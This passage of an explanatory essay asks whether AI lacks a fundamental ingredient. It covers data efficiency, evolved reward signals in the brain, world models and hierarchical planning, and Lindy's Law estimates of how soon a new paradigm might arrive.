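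Neither ratio measures the learning method alone. A child also learns from seeing, touching and being corrected, and starts with whatever evolution built in. The model learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any child. A fairer test would measure how much text the model needs to learn what the child knows.

Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that models generalise much worse than people, which he regards as a fundamental problem. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, thinks models memorise too much. He wants to strip out most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up facts it lacks, and he has suggested that about a billion parameters might be enough. Such a core would take 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token at inference, a 37th of what DeepSeek-V3 uses, but developers might still have to train a much larger model first to find out what belongs in the core.

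Learning from few examples is possible only if the world is regular. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) propose that useful functions are built from small parts, each with only a few inputs. Suppose a result depends on eight inputs with ten possible values each. A learner that treats every combination separately has 100 million cases to learn. If the result comes from combining the inputs in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on, the learner has seven small functions to learn with 100 cases each, or 700 in total. Poggio and Gabrieli believe deep networks already exploit this structure. They find that a theory of why the networks work is missing, but they don't claim that having one would close the gap with people.

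Companies can reply that they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a conversation, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games are good evidence that this has improved.

The reply works best for skills that a model can easily practise many times. Patel calls a task "grindable" if developers can run many identical attempts at it. Programming is grindable because a thousand copies of a model can start from the same unfinished program. Ordering goods online is less grindable because Amazon would block a thousand automated shoppers, so developers have to build imitation websites instead. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use computers than to write code.

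AI systems can hardly learn to run a company or win an election through mass trial and error. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, but nobody can run 5.3 million companies for six months each to see which decisions worked. A more efficient learner would save compute and also make it possible to train such skills. Practice on other tasks might make this possible anyway if it carries over, which Patel considers an open question.

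### Rewards supplied by evolution

People may learn efficiently because evolution shaped what their brains learn. In an interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have neglected training objectives, preferring simple ones such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have given different parts of the brain many different objectives and switched them on at different ages, like a curriculum.

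In the version he describes, the cortex could be fairly uniform, and each area might be a general predictor that can fill in any part of its input from any other part. With ten variables, each of which can be known, unknown or irrelevant, such a predictor would cover 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, different questions. A network trained to fill in one particular blank can answer only one of them.

Marblestone favours Byrnes's explanation of how genes could reward something they have no way to describe. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem has inborn reactions and some crude senses of its own, so it can make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her, without any concept of a spider.

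Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex. This works like the toy classifier, with "flinch" as the label. Suppose the predictor gives a flinch a probability of 0.1 just before one happens, while the cortex's "spider" neurons have an activity of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on those neurons rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.45. After a few such experiences, the sentence "there's a spider on your back" is enough to set off the alarm. The genes supplied only the flinch, and learning connected it to the idea of a spider. Byrnes thinks shame and the wish for status work similarly.

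If this is right, we would learn little about the missing ingredient from finding that the cortex is uniform, because much of the brain's advantage would come from outside it.

There is better evidence that inborn teaching signals exist than that they explain why people learn so efficiently. Marblestone mentions the superior colliculus, a visual structure below the cortex with an inborn ability to detect faces and threats. But he calls Byrnes's theory very speculative and finds it hard to say what the next experiment should be. Language models acquired a wide range of skills mostly from one simple objective, which is evidence that such signals may not be necessary. When Patel asked whether developers could get flexible prediction just by hiding different parts of the data in training, Marblestone said that might work.

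Such rewards would require few resources by three of the four measures. If they took 10,000 lines of code of 40 characters each, the description would be 400 kilobytes, about 1/2,000 of what the genome can hold. A thousand predictors that each read 10,000 signals ten times a second would need about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, tiny compared with 10¹⁵ for a brain. The rewards might also reduce training compute by directing the learner to what matters. But the research could require a lot of resources. Evolution tested its versions over whole lifetimes, and researchers too may see a reward's effect only after a long period of learning.

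### World models and planning

A world model predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the system acted differently. Planning means using these predictions to compare actions before taking one. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the networks used for image recognition, thinks deep learning may lead to general intelligence, but not through language models. Gary Marcus expects general intelligence to come from deep learning combined with something else.

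LeCun is interested in energy-based models, which score how well a whole combination of facts fits together. For example, a picture of a glass falling off a table fits well with a later picture of broken glass and badly with a later picture of the glass on the ceiling. Like Marblestone's general predictor, such a model can fill in whichever part is missing.

The best-known result of this programme is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun worked there. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting missing parts in an abstract form instead of pixel by pixel. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressively little robot data, but the model had already trained on far more video, and moving an object across a table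 requires only a short plan.

Planning many steps ahead requires some way to avoid examining every possibility. With ten choices at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹² possible sequences. Given three good intermediate goals, a planner can divide the task into four stages of three steps, with 1,000 sequences each, and examine only 4,000. This method, called hierarchical planning, can greatly reduce the computation needed to use a world model. The main difficulty is finding good intermediate goals.

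*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, learning from video, continual learning, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to discover how a game works and then act on what it has found. Astra must have had some usable model of those games, whether or not anyone designed one into it. But a puzzle game is tidy and fully visible on a screen, so this success is weaker evidence about how Astra would do in places like kitchens and building sites.

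### Whether a new idea would mean a long delay

Even if one of these ingredients is essential, general intelligence might not be far away. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates the delay with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Applied to the time since the last big advance, it gives

chance of another within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last one).

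Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. The chance of an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, reaches 25% after about five years. He notes that people who expect language models alone to be enough often predict a similar wait.

The table applies the formula to other dates on Alexander's list.

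| Last advance of the same size | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

How soon AI gets the missing ingredient depends almost entirely on how big an advance it needs, which people disagree about. The next big advance may also not be the one that general intelligence requires. If general intelligence requires two separate advances as large as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of having both within three years is only about 6%, assuming that neither helps with the other. The chance could be higher because, as Alexander points out, AI has far more researchers than it used to, and AI systems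 may soon speed up the search.

He also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling up the old one still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would try the many existing proposals and find a replacement within months. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to building bigger systems. Those systems now exist, so a company could give a promising method enormous amounts of compute almost at once.

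This is a good reason not to assume that a new idea would take decades to matter, especially if it runs well on existing chips. It gives less reason to expect a quick search for that idea, since proposals that work in small experiments often disappoint at scale. If the new method has to learn from months of work in real companies or laboratories, more computing power won't shorten that time.
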